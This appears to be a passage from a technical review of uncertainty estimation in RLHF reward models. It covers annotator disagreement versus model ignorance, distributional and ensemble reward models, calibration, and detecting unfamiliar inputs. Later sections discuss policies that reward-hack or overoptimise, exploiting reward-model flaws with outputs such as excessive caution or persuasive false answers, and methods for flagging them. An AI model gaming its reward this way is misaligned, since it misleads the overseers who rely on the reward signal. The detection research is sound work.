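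A version built on Qwen3-4B scored 60.5 per cent on the benchmark RM-Bench with one example and 70.8 per cent with 64, compared with 70.2 per cent for a conventional reward model. The team also reversed the preferences in a fraction of the examples and measured how closely the model's choices followed that fraction. With 32 examples from a safety dataset, the average gap was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained with examples in its prompt, 0.25 for the Beta version without the KL penalty and 0.10 with it. The benefit came from the penalty and not from the Beta distribution alone.

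For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiplied each response's utility by the softplus of its confidence score. A small policy trained on this reward solved 53.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4 per cent for a conventional reward model and 50.4 per cent for exact answer checking. With a different λ, it solved 50.2 per cent. Adding the same constant to every utility also changes how responses are rewarded, although it leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If two responses have utilities of 2 and 1 and multipliers of 1 and 3, their rewards are 2 and 3. Subtracting 2 from both utilities makes the rewards 0 and −3, which reverses their order.

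The confidence score also doesn't estimate what the training data leave unknown. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the loss for any comparison is lowest at τ = 2 + N/λ. With λ = 0.1, the best τ is 82 for eight examples and 642 for 64 examples, whether or not the responses are familiar. If annotators disagree about a comparison, the best mean moves towards 0.5, but the best τ stays the same.

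## Separating annotator disagreement from model ignorance

A reward model might predict an even split between responses A and B for at least four reasons. The responses may be equally good, so each annotator is equally likely to choose either one. Half the annotators may firmly prefer A and the other half B. The annotators may be careless. Or nine out of ten people may prefer A, but the reward model has not learned this.

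A single label per pair cannot distinguish annotator disagreement from model ignorance, and a network that memorised every label would detect no disagreement. A reward model learns that a kind of pair is contested only if it treats similar pairs alike and their labels conflict.

### What extra labels can reveal

Better data can separate the four cases. The table shows idealised results for each.

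| Reason for the even prediction | Two people agree | One person asked twice agrees | People choose correctly on an easy pair | Ratings of A and B out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal quality | 50% | 50% | Nearly always | 4 and 4 |
| Divided population | 50% | 100% | Nearly always | 5 and 2, or 2 and 5 |
| Careless annotators | 50% | 50% | 50% | Random |
| Ignorant model (90% prefer A) | 82% | 100% | Nearly always | Mostly 5 and 2 |

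If several people label the same pair and agree, but the reward model is still uncertain, the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. Recording who gave each label, and asking some people twice, shows whether the population is divided, because people with different preferences will disagree with each other but repeat their own answers. However, some may repeat an answer only because they remember it. Pairs in which one response is clearly better help identify careless annotators. Ratings also help because they show how strongly each person prefers one response.

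A few labels per pair are weak evidence of how much people disagree. Three annotators will all agree 25 per cent of the time on an evenly split pair, and 73 per cent of the time on a pair where 90 per cent of people prefer A.

Different patterns of disagreement can also produce the same agreement rate across a dataset. For example, two labels from the simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues used agreed about 62 per cent of the time. This could happen if people split about 75 to 25 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 24 per cent of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A third label per pair would not distinguish these cases, because all three would match 43 per cent of the time in both. If a fraction p of people prefer response A, two labels match with probability 1 − 2p(1−p) and three with probability 1 − 3p(1−p), so both rates depend only on the average of p(1−p) across pairs.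 Four labels would all match 31.2 per cent of the time in the first case and 33.5 per cent in the second.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

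Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose this information has a utility of −1 for the 80 per cent with high incomes and 10 for the other 20 per cent, and alternative content has a utility of 0 for everyone. The grant information has the higher average utility, at 1.2, but loses 80 per cent of comparisons. If its utility for low-income students were only 1, its average utility would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be the same.

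Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone. Standard training does recover it if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. The problem arises when some responses are more divisive than others.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. The distribution is meant to describe hidden context and not a lack of data, so it should keep its width even with unlimited comparisons. In one version, the reward model has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The loss when an annotator prefers A to B is

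−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of utility values and counts a tie as half a win.

They tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not indicate which criterion applied. To measure hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the total variance in utility that comes from differences between the predicted means.

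| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², fixed utility values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict between the criteria, since r² was lowest on the combined data. But they gave very different values for the same data, so a single r² does not measure how much disagreement there is.

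The team also tested whether the distributions could help against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The fixed-value version did so for 32.1 per cent using the mean of its distribution and 13.4 per cent using the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent either way, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

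### How variance trades off against reward

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves the loss above unchanged, so a standard deviation of 3 indicates how divisive a response is only when compared with the differences between means.

Even with the scale fixed, different combinations of mean and variance can produce the same win rate. A divisive response with mean 2 and standard deviation 3 beats a poor response with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 74 per cent of the time, and so does a mediocre response with mean 0.89 and standard deviation 1. If two responses have equal means, the predicted split is even whatever their variances, so we can't learn how divisive either is by comparing them with each other.

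Comparing more responses to the same prompt helps identify the variances. With two responses, there are two unknowns after fixing the origin and scale, but only one observable win rate. With five, there are eight unknowns and ten win rates, so the variances can be identifiable if annotators compare every pair many times and the means differ. When each prompt has only two responses, the reward model has to rely on similarities between prompts.

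The formula also treats the utilities of A and B as independent draws, although the same person judges both. Suppose half the annotators would rate A 5 and B 4, and the other half, who are stricter, would rate them 3 and 2. Everyone prefers A, but A would win only 75 per cent of the time if the two ratings were drawn independently. Training on the comparisons would therefore shrink the variances, even though the ratings vary.

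Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, combine normally distributed rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that A wins is the average of σ(d), where the reward difference d is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which the team estimates by sampling. A common approximation is

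P(A beats B) ≈ σ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + π(s_A² + s_B²)/8) )

The sigmoid fixes the overall scale of the rewards, but a larger margin can still offset a larger variance. Response A has an 88 per cent chance of winning if the margin is 2 and there is no variance, or if the margin is 4.07 and each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2.

Minimizing this loss raises the variance wherever the mean scores favor the rejected response. If the chosen response scores 2 points below the rejected one, the loss is 2.13 with no variance and 1.30 when both scores have a standard deviation of 2. The reduction is the same whether the annotator has unusual tastes or the reward model has misjudged the responses.

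### Learning the spread from ratings

Ratings avoid the problem of scale, because a one-point difference on the rating scale has a fixed size. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a model called URM on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as helpfulness. URM predicts a normal distribution for each quality. For a rating R, the loss is, up to a constant,

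log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

The best predicted variance, s², is the average squared error over the responses that the network treats alike, so it includes the model's own errors as well as annotator disagreement. If annotators' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 but the predicted mean is off by 1, the best s² is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The model would then predict a standard deviation of 1.12, more than twice the real spread among annotators.

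Lou and colleagues also tried sampling a score from the predicted distribution and minimising its squared distance from the rating. The expected loss is (R − μ)² + s², which is always lowest at s = 0, and the predicted spread did become very small in practice. Even so, this version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, a test of how often reward models choose the better response. The version trained with the first loss, which the team used to measure uncertainty, scored 91.7. Both started from a reward model that scored 92.5, so these scores are not evidence that modelling disagreement improves accuracy.

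An ensemble of such models could in principle separate disagreement from ignorance. The average of the members' variances estimates the spread among annotators, and the variance of their means estimates the model's ignorance. If three members predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 4, the estimates are 4 for disagreement and 1 for ignorance. URME, an ensemble of three URMs, measures epistemic uncertainty by the largest gap between its members' rewards. But an error shared by all three means still inflates the variances and doesn't widen the gap.

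A normal distribution also describes a divided population badly. If half the annotators rate a response 1 and the other half rate it 5, the best-fitting normal distribution is centred on 3, a rating nobody gave. Quantile heads avoid this by predicting several percentiles of the ratings. The loss for the 90th percentile weights each point of underestimation nine times as heavily as each point of overestimation, so it is lowest when about 90 per cent of ratings fall below the prediction. In this example, the 10th percentile would be 1 and the 90th would be 5. Lou and colleagues cite QRM, which Nicolai Dorka proposed in 2024, as a reward model trained by quantile regression.

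### Distributions with several peaks

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) read a distribution over ratings from the probabilities a language model gives to the digits 1 to 9. They argue that a distribution with several peaks can represent disagreement among annotators. However, they train the model on comparisons, and their basic loss counts only cases where the chosen response gets a strictly higher rating.

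This can create peaks where there is no division. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally good and annotators pick between them at random. Giving both a rating of 5 makes every label impossible under the model, so the loss is infinite. The loss reaches its minimum when A always gets 5 and B gets 1 or 9 with equal probability, which makes B look divisive. The fixed-value version by Siththaranjan and colleagues counts ties as half, so both descriptions have the same loss and the loss can't be used to choose between them.

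Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, model the reward as a mixture of normal distributions, with the aim of separating conflicting tastes from uncertainty. The method has two stages:

1. Train several "experts" on a frozen backbone, each with one head for the mean and one for the standard deviation. A large standard deviation shrinks an expert's predicted margin, so conflicting comparisons affect it less and it can specialise in others.
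2. Freeze the experts and train a router that reads the prompt and decides how much weight each expert gets.

On RPR, a dataset in which preferences depend on criteria such as humour or scientific rigour, the experts split into two groups whose preferences were strongly negatively correlated, which suggests that the means capture conflicting criteria. With a 3-billion-parameter backbone, PRISM's average accuracy on RPR was 83.2 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent for a single Bradley-Terry head and 82.2 per cent for MiCRo, an earlier mixture method. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 79.1, 76.3 and 78.3 per cent, in the same order. PRISM and MiCRo used contextual information that the single head lacked, so PRISM's lead of about one point over MiCRo is a fairer measure of what it adds.

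The free constant in reward scores causes a further problem. Zhou and colleagues' first stage uses only differences between scores from the same expert, so it does not determine each expert's constant. Their second stage, however, compares each expert's score for the chosen response with every expert's score for the rejected one. Suppose two experts have equal weights and tiny standard deviations, and one scores A and B at 6 and 5 while the other scores them at 1 and 0. Each expert alone gives A an almost 100 per cent chance of being better, but the mixture gives it only 75 per cent, because the second expert's score for A is below the first expert's score for B.

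### Differences between annotators

Information about annotators makes it possible to model the differences between them directly. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward function but that some people follow it more consistently. An annotator with characteristics v chooses A over B with probability

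σ( κ(v) · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) )

where κ is what they call the annotator's rationality. At κ = 0 the choice is random, and a negative κ means the annotator tends to choose the worse response. Doubling every κ and halving every reward would give the same probabilities, so the researchers fix part of κ in advance.

The team used the PRISM alignment dataset, which is unrelated to the PRISM reward model. They converted its feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries into 42,306 comparisons. The estimated κ was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly.

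Calling κ rationality is questionable, because a group whose members have different tastes also gets a low value. Suppose most groups choose A 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to κ = 1 and a margin of 2. In another group, 60 per cent of people share this taste and 40 per cent have the opposite one. This group chooses A 58 per cent of the time, which gives κ = 0.15, the same as for a group that chooses almost at random. The formula does not distinguish these two groups, though repeated labels from the same people could.

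Liu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the rewards, which measure epistemic uncertainty under their assumptions. In simulations at four test points, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true reward 92 to 94 per cent of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95 per cent with 600. At one of these points, the average interval width fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while the randomness of individual labels stayed the same.

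Their intervals for the difference between two responses are less reliable. They add the two variances because the responses come from different language models, but much of this uncertainty may cancel in the difference, as it does with a Bayesian linear head.

### Whether the two estimates stay separate

Researchers disagree about what a variance head measures. *RewardUQ* classifies the head's output as aleatoric uncertainty, while Zhou and colleagues call it epistemic, a term they also apply to annotators' lack of expertise or conviction.

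Lou and colleagues present URM's predicted variance as a measure of annotator disagreement, but their experiments suggest that it reflects both annotator disagreement and model ignorance. They used multiplication problems with random numbers as unfamiliar inputs, and the variance was much larger on these than on responses from HelpSteer2. Competent annotators would have little to disagree about on these problems, because each has one correct answer. The gaps between URME's members also grew, as epistemic uncertainty should.

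Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses. This score rose as they reversed more of the training labels, peaked when half were reversed, and then fell. It was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat. Noisy labels and unfamiliar text can both raise the score, so a high value could come from either.

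Ensemble disagreement did not follow the same pattern when labels were reversed. An ensemble that measured only epistemic uncertainty should not follow it, because members that have all learned an even split agree with each other, but the team counts this result against ensembles. The overlap score has its own flaw, since two responses with identical reward distributions overlap completely, however precisely the model knows their rewards. It can also make an overestimated reward look certain. If all standard deviations are 1, a response that scores 4 points above another has an overlap with it of only 0.14.

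Training also does not ensure that a variance head will predict higher variance on unfamiliar inputs. Like the mean, the variance is a learned function, and the loss includes only training examples, so its output on anything else is an extrapolation. The increase observed on multiplication problems may not hold for other inputs.

Lou and colleagues did not compare predicted variance with the spread of several annotators' ratings of the same response, which would directly test whether the variance tracks disagreement. The HH-RLHF result is better evidence because the source of the conflict is known, but that conflict is between two sets of instructions, and disagreements between individuals may be harder to detect.

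A more basic objection is that the distinction between annotator disagreement and model ignorance depends on the reward model's inputs. In HH-RLHF, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness looks random only because the inputs don't include the criterion the annotator used. If they did, much of it would become predictable. As noted earlier, whether data reduce uncertainty depends on the kind of data. The distinction can still be useful once the inputs and the type of label are fixed, because one can then test whether another label would change the prediction.

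Lou and colleagues accept that annotator disagreement and model ignorance are hard to separate, but argue that high uncertainty from either source makes a reward unreliable. They conclude that developers can filter out responses with highly uncertain rewards without knowing the cause. In their tests, accuracy was higher on the responses that remained.

### What goes wrong when they are confused

Filtering or penalising every uncertain reward can suppress answers that some people value highly. In the Pell Grant example, the 1st percentile of utility is −1 for the grant information and 0 for the alternative. The rule that made harmful answers less attractive would therefore keep the information from the students who need it, even if the model predicted everyone's utilities exactly.

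Treating dissent as noise can have a similar effect during training. In the example with κ = 0.15, a label for B changes the reward weights about a tenth as much as the same label from someone with κ = 1. The 40 per cent of the group who consistently prefer B would have little influence on the reward.

Confusing annotator disagreement with model ignorance also wastes labels. Suppose 400 people have already compared one pair and split evenly, while nobody has compared another. A model with a uniform prior on each pair's preference probability predicts 50 per cent for both, so a rule that selects pairs for labelling by how uncertain their outcomes are would rank them equally. But one more label would move the first prediction by about 0.1 percentage points and the second by about 17.

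## How well disagreement predicts error and flags unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty estimate is useful to the extent that it is high where the reward model is wrong. Researchers test this by comparing the model's probabilities with observed frequencies (calibration), checking whether disagreement is larger where errors are larger (rank correlation), and checking whether disagreement is larger on inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection). A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

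### What each test measures

Spearman's rank correlation tests whether error rises with the members' disagreement, which the usual calibration error doesn't. It is 1 if ranking the inputs by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Calculating the errors requires the true preference probabilities, which a dataset with one label per comparison doesn't provide.

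Out-of-distribution detection is easier to test because it needs no preference labels. The researcher collects familiar and unfamiliar inputs, measures the ensemble's disagreement on each, and flags every input whose disagreement exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags more familiar ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises it as the probability that a random unfamiliar input has higher disagreement than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

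The next table shows two invented ensembles that make the same errors but disagree in different places.

| Comparison | Error in probability | Disagreement, ensemble P | Disagreement, ensemble Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Familiar 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Familiar 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
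| Unfamiliar 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Rank correlation with error** | | **0.03** | **1** |
| **AUROC** | | **1** | **0.56** |

Disagreement in ensemble P separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly but is almost unrelated to error. Ensemble Q's disagreement ranks the errors perfectly, but it detects unfamiliar inputs only slightly better than chance. When each familiar input is paired with each unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar input has more disagreement in only five of the nine pairs.

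Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why the tests give different results. The best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_ood and p_id are the probability densities of unfamiliar and familiar inputs. Neither density depends on labels or the model's predictions. Error is a different quantity, and they measure it as regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

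One study tested fourteen uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, on images that many people had labelled. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image, it ranked the methods by how well they identified regret, and again by how well they detected unfamiliar images. The two rankings correlated at 0.18 for images somewhat like the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. The regret rankings from different random seeds correlated at 0.93, so noise doesn't explain the mismatch. On a dataset of guessed ages, the regret and detection rankings agreed better, at 0.64 and 0.47.

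In another image benchmark, *probly* (2026), a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images but had no clear lead in selective prediction, where a model declines to answer when it is least certain. A high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore poor evidence that a reward-model ensemble's disagreement predicts its errors, although these rankings come from image models and might differ for text.

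### Gleave and Irving's tests on summaries

Gleave and Irving used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 comparisons available for training. Their main ensemble started from a language model with 417 million parameters. In an active-learning test, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and bought the label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried four rules for choosing the one:

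- **Random:** any of the 16.
- **Uncertainty sampling:** the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50 per cent.
- **Variance:** the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most.
- **Thompson sampling:** the comparison for which a randomly chosen member predicted the highest reward.

Across five seeds, no rule did significantly better than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and also when the reward models were tested on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

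They suspected that uncertainty sampling failed because it selects comparisons that people disagree on, and the labels for those are mostly noise. Even a reward model trained on all the comparisons matched the annotators' choices only 62 per cent of the time. The variance rule is meant to avoid this problem, so its failure is more surprising. The ensemble's disagreement might be a poor guide to error, or the comparisons might be about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could help much.

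Knowing the errors exactly might not have helped either. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which inputs to label on several image datasets, and the resulting models were generally about as accurate as models trained on randomly chosen inputs, or less accurate. A label is valuable if it improves predictions across many inputs, and an input with a large error may be too unusual for its label to do so. The active-learning result alone is therefore weak evidence about how well disagreement predicts error.

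Gleave and Irving's second experiment directly tested whether disagreement predicts error. They trained an oracle model on the full human dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from those probabilities. For each test comparison, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities.

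The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from about 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, the one with more disagreement out of two random comparisons would have the larger error about 58 per cent of the time with three members and 62 per cent with 42. Larger language models also gave modestly higher correlations.

The ensembles stayed well calibrated on the unfamiliar news summaries but did poorly on another test. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

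They acknowledge that summarisation is a narrow task on which random choice may be hard to beat, and that they tested only ensembles. They also note that the algorithm could choose only from existing pairs, although newly generated pairs might have been more informative. Another limit is that the oracle was a trained model standing in for people, so if it and the ensemble both overvalued long summaries, their shared mistake would count as correct. Later studies with other methods and data did find gains from using uncertainty to choose what to label.

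### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compared 20 MLP heads on a frozen backbone, eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear head, and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks on a policy trained by direct preference optimisation. The reward models started from either Qwen3 general language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. To limit compute, the study used the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. It trained each method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

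Each method assigns a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and *RewardUQ* turns them into an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. For example, suppose the rewards are 2 and 1 and β = 2. If both responses have a u of 0.2, the intervals are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction is confident. If both have a u of 0.3, the intervals overlap and the prediction is unconfident.

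The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score combines them:

RS_α = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

CT and CF are the numbers of confident true and confident false predictions, and T and F are the total numbers of true and false predictions. With α = 0, the score depends only on whether the model is confident more often when right than when wrong. With α = 1, the score is the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate, which gives accuracy much more weight. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

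Suppose three reward models each make 100 predictions. Model A has a useful uncertainty estimate, while models B and C are always confident.

| | Confident, right | Unconfident, right | Confident, wrong | Unconfident, wrong | RS₀ | RS₀.₂ | RS₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 4 | 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Model B | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

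At α = 0.2, model A scores higher than model B, which is equally accurate, but lower than model C, which has no useful uncertainty estimate. A higher score may therefore reflect better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

The score also depends on the margin between the two rewards. If every response had the same u, predictions with large margins would still count as confident and those with small margins as unconfident. Since wrong predictions tend to have small margins, a constant u could score well. *RewardUQ* compares its four methods only with each other, not with this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the variation in u contributes to the score.

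The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the MLP heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Skywork models gave higher accuracy and higher confident-true rates, especially for the two methods that leave the backbone frozen. When the starting model was a general Qwen3 model, those two methods did worse than adapters and dropout, which let the features adapt to the preference data.

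Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Their confident-true rate rose faster than their confident-false rate fell.

The methods differed much less in calibration. Their expected calibration errors were mostly below 0.10, and *RewardUQ* also found few problems with the bounds that the intervals imply for preference probabilities. One exception was the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bound error rose sharply. However, bound error counts only observed frequencies that fall outside the bounds, so a method that gave every comparison a range from 0 to 1 would have no bound error.

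The study left out policy optimisation to assess the quality of the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Its rankings therefore do not show which method would best protect a policy from overoptimisation.

### Tests with unfamiliar prompts and responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a single reward model trained on English summaries and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar text. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

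| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. Translating only the prompts made accuracy slightly worse but calibration better.

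In another test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Good calibration on unfamiliar text doesn't show that the rewards are useful, because a model that guesses at random and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. The researchers note that the original labels may not apply to heavily scrambled text.

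The detector computed an energy score, −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), from the rewards of the two responses and flagged comparisons with high scores as unfamiliar. It was better than chance but far from reliable. A threshold that flagged 95 per cent of the comparisons with both parts translated also flagged 60 per cent of the English ones.

The energy score is also a poor fit for reward models, because adding a constant to every reward changes the energy score but not the preferences. Rewards of 5 and 4 give the same preference as −5 and −6, but the energy scores are −5.3 and 4.7. A high reward also produces a low energy score, which marks an input as familiar. A response that wins a very high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward model would therefore look especially familiar, when a developer needs it to be flagged.

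Reward models in an ensemble appear to disagree more on unfamiliar text. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models performed almost identically on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, and the gaps between Lou and colleagues' three reward models widened on multiplication problems. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) relies on such findings and uses the standard deviation across reward models to detect unfamiliar responses.

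*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured how much ten reward models built on Gemma-2B-IT differed in the rewards they gave to the preferred responses in four RewardBench categories. It interprets this variance as real differences in learned preferences. But raw rewards can also vary because of the free additive constants in each model's rewards, and the size of the variance alone does not show whether the models differ more where they are wrong.

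These results make it likely that average disagreement rises on some kinds of unfamiliar text. They don't establish how reliably it flags an individual response, which depends on how much the scores for familiar and unfamiliar text overlap. They also cover few kinds of shift. LeVine and colleagues, for example, left changes in style and topic for future work.

### Why disagreement need not grow with distance

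Training pushes ensemble members to agree on the training comparisons, but nothing in it makes them disagree elsewhere. If they all learn the same trend, they will extend it in much the same way. The Bayesian linear head in the earlier example predicted that reward would keep rising with length, and an ensemble can make the same mistake. If three members predict rewards of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 times length, they will score a response of length 3 between 5.7 and 6.3, even if annotators would find it tedious.

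The backbone can also make unfamiliar text look familiar. LeVine and colleagues suggest that multilingual pretraining may give a French sentence features similar to those of its English translation. That would help a reward model judge French, but the heads would disagree no more about the French than about the English, even if French annotators had different preferences. Many language models rescale the final feature vector to a roughly fixed length, which limits how much the scores of linear heads can differ, however unfamiliar the text is.

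Reward models can disagree more on responses that are closer to their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy with increasingly strong penalties for departing from the original model. They evaluated each version's responses with three bootstrapped reward models. As the penalty rose, the responses moved closer to the average of the reward-model training data in feature space, but mean disagreement increased from 1.80 to 2.09.

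This is weak evidence of a general pattern. Three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and one of the paper's figure captions describes the responses as unfamiliar to the reward model, which contradicts the text.

### Measuring distance directly

Instead of relying on disagreement, a developer can measure how far a response's features are from those of familiar text. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) describes two common ways to do this. One measures the distance to the nearest training examples. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the familiar features vary in each direction:

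D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the feature vector of the new response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the feature vectors of familiar responses. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the mean by 1 in only the first feature has a D² of 1, which is unremarkable. If it differs by 1 in only the second feature, D² is 100.

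*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changed the reward model to make such distances more informative. Its encoder turns each prompt-response pair into a normal distribution over a latent vector, a compressed set of features from which a small network predicts the reward. Training combines the usual preference loss with a penalty on the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one. Because keeping information increases the penalty, the encoder tends to drop whatever does not help predict preferences.

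They asked GPT-4 to identify overoptimised responses, and most of these lay far from the starting policy's responses in the latent space. To track such outliers during training, they calculate a Cluster Separation Index:

1. Group the optimised policy's responses into clusters in the latent space and find the centre of each.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest response by the starting policy.
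3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, it rises to 45 + 80 = 125. When the team optimised a policy against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared.

This method depends on the bottleneck. In reward models without one, Miao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between latent outliers and overoptimised responses, so a developer can't assume that distances in an ordinary reward model's features will work. The test also used GPT-4 to check for known problems, such as excessive caution and meaningless repetition, so it provides less evidence about subtler failures, such as a persuasive but false answer.

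The index describes a batch of responses. To test individual responses, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure each one's Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses in the same latent space, as described in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. If the starting policy's responses are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which they use to calculate a p-value. They flag responses with p-values below a threshold such as 0.01, at which about 1 per cent of the starting policy's own responses would be flagged by chance. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of the optimised policy's responses that are flagged, and they use it to measure the severity of reward hacking. They report that the outlier pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets.

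Both versions measure distance from the starting policy, not from the reward model's training comparisons, so a new response could count as an outlier even if the reward model was trained on many like it.

### Likelihood as a measure of familiarity

Another option is to use the probability that a language model assigns to the text, on the assumption that unfamiliar text is improbable. The total probability depends heavily on length. A garbled response of 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −5 has a total of −100, which is higher than the −400 of a fluent response of 200 tokens averaging −2. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but repetitive text is easy to predict once the repetition starts, so it can look familiar even when it is useless.

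During policy optimisation, the ideal detector described by Paplhám and colleagues is often available. If familiar responses are those from the original policy π₀ and unfamiliar ones those from the optimised policy π, both to the same prompts, the density ratio is

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

A developer with access to both policies can calculate it without a reward model, and the usual KL penalty is based on it.

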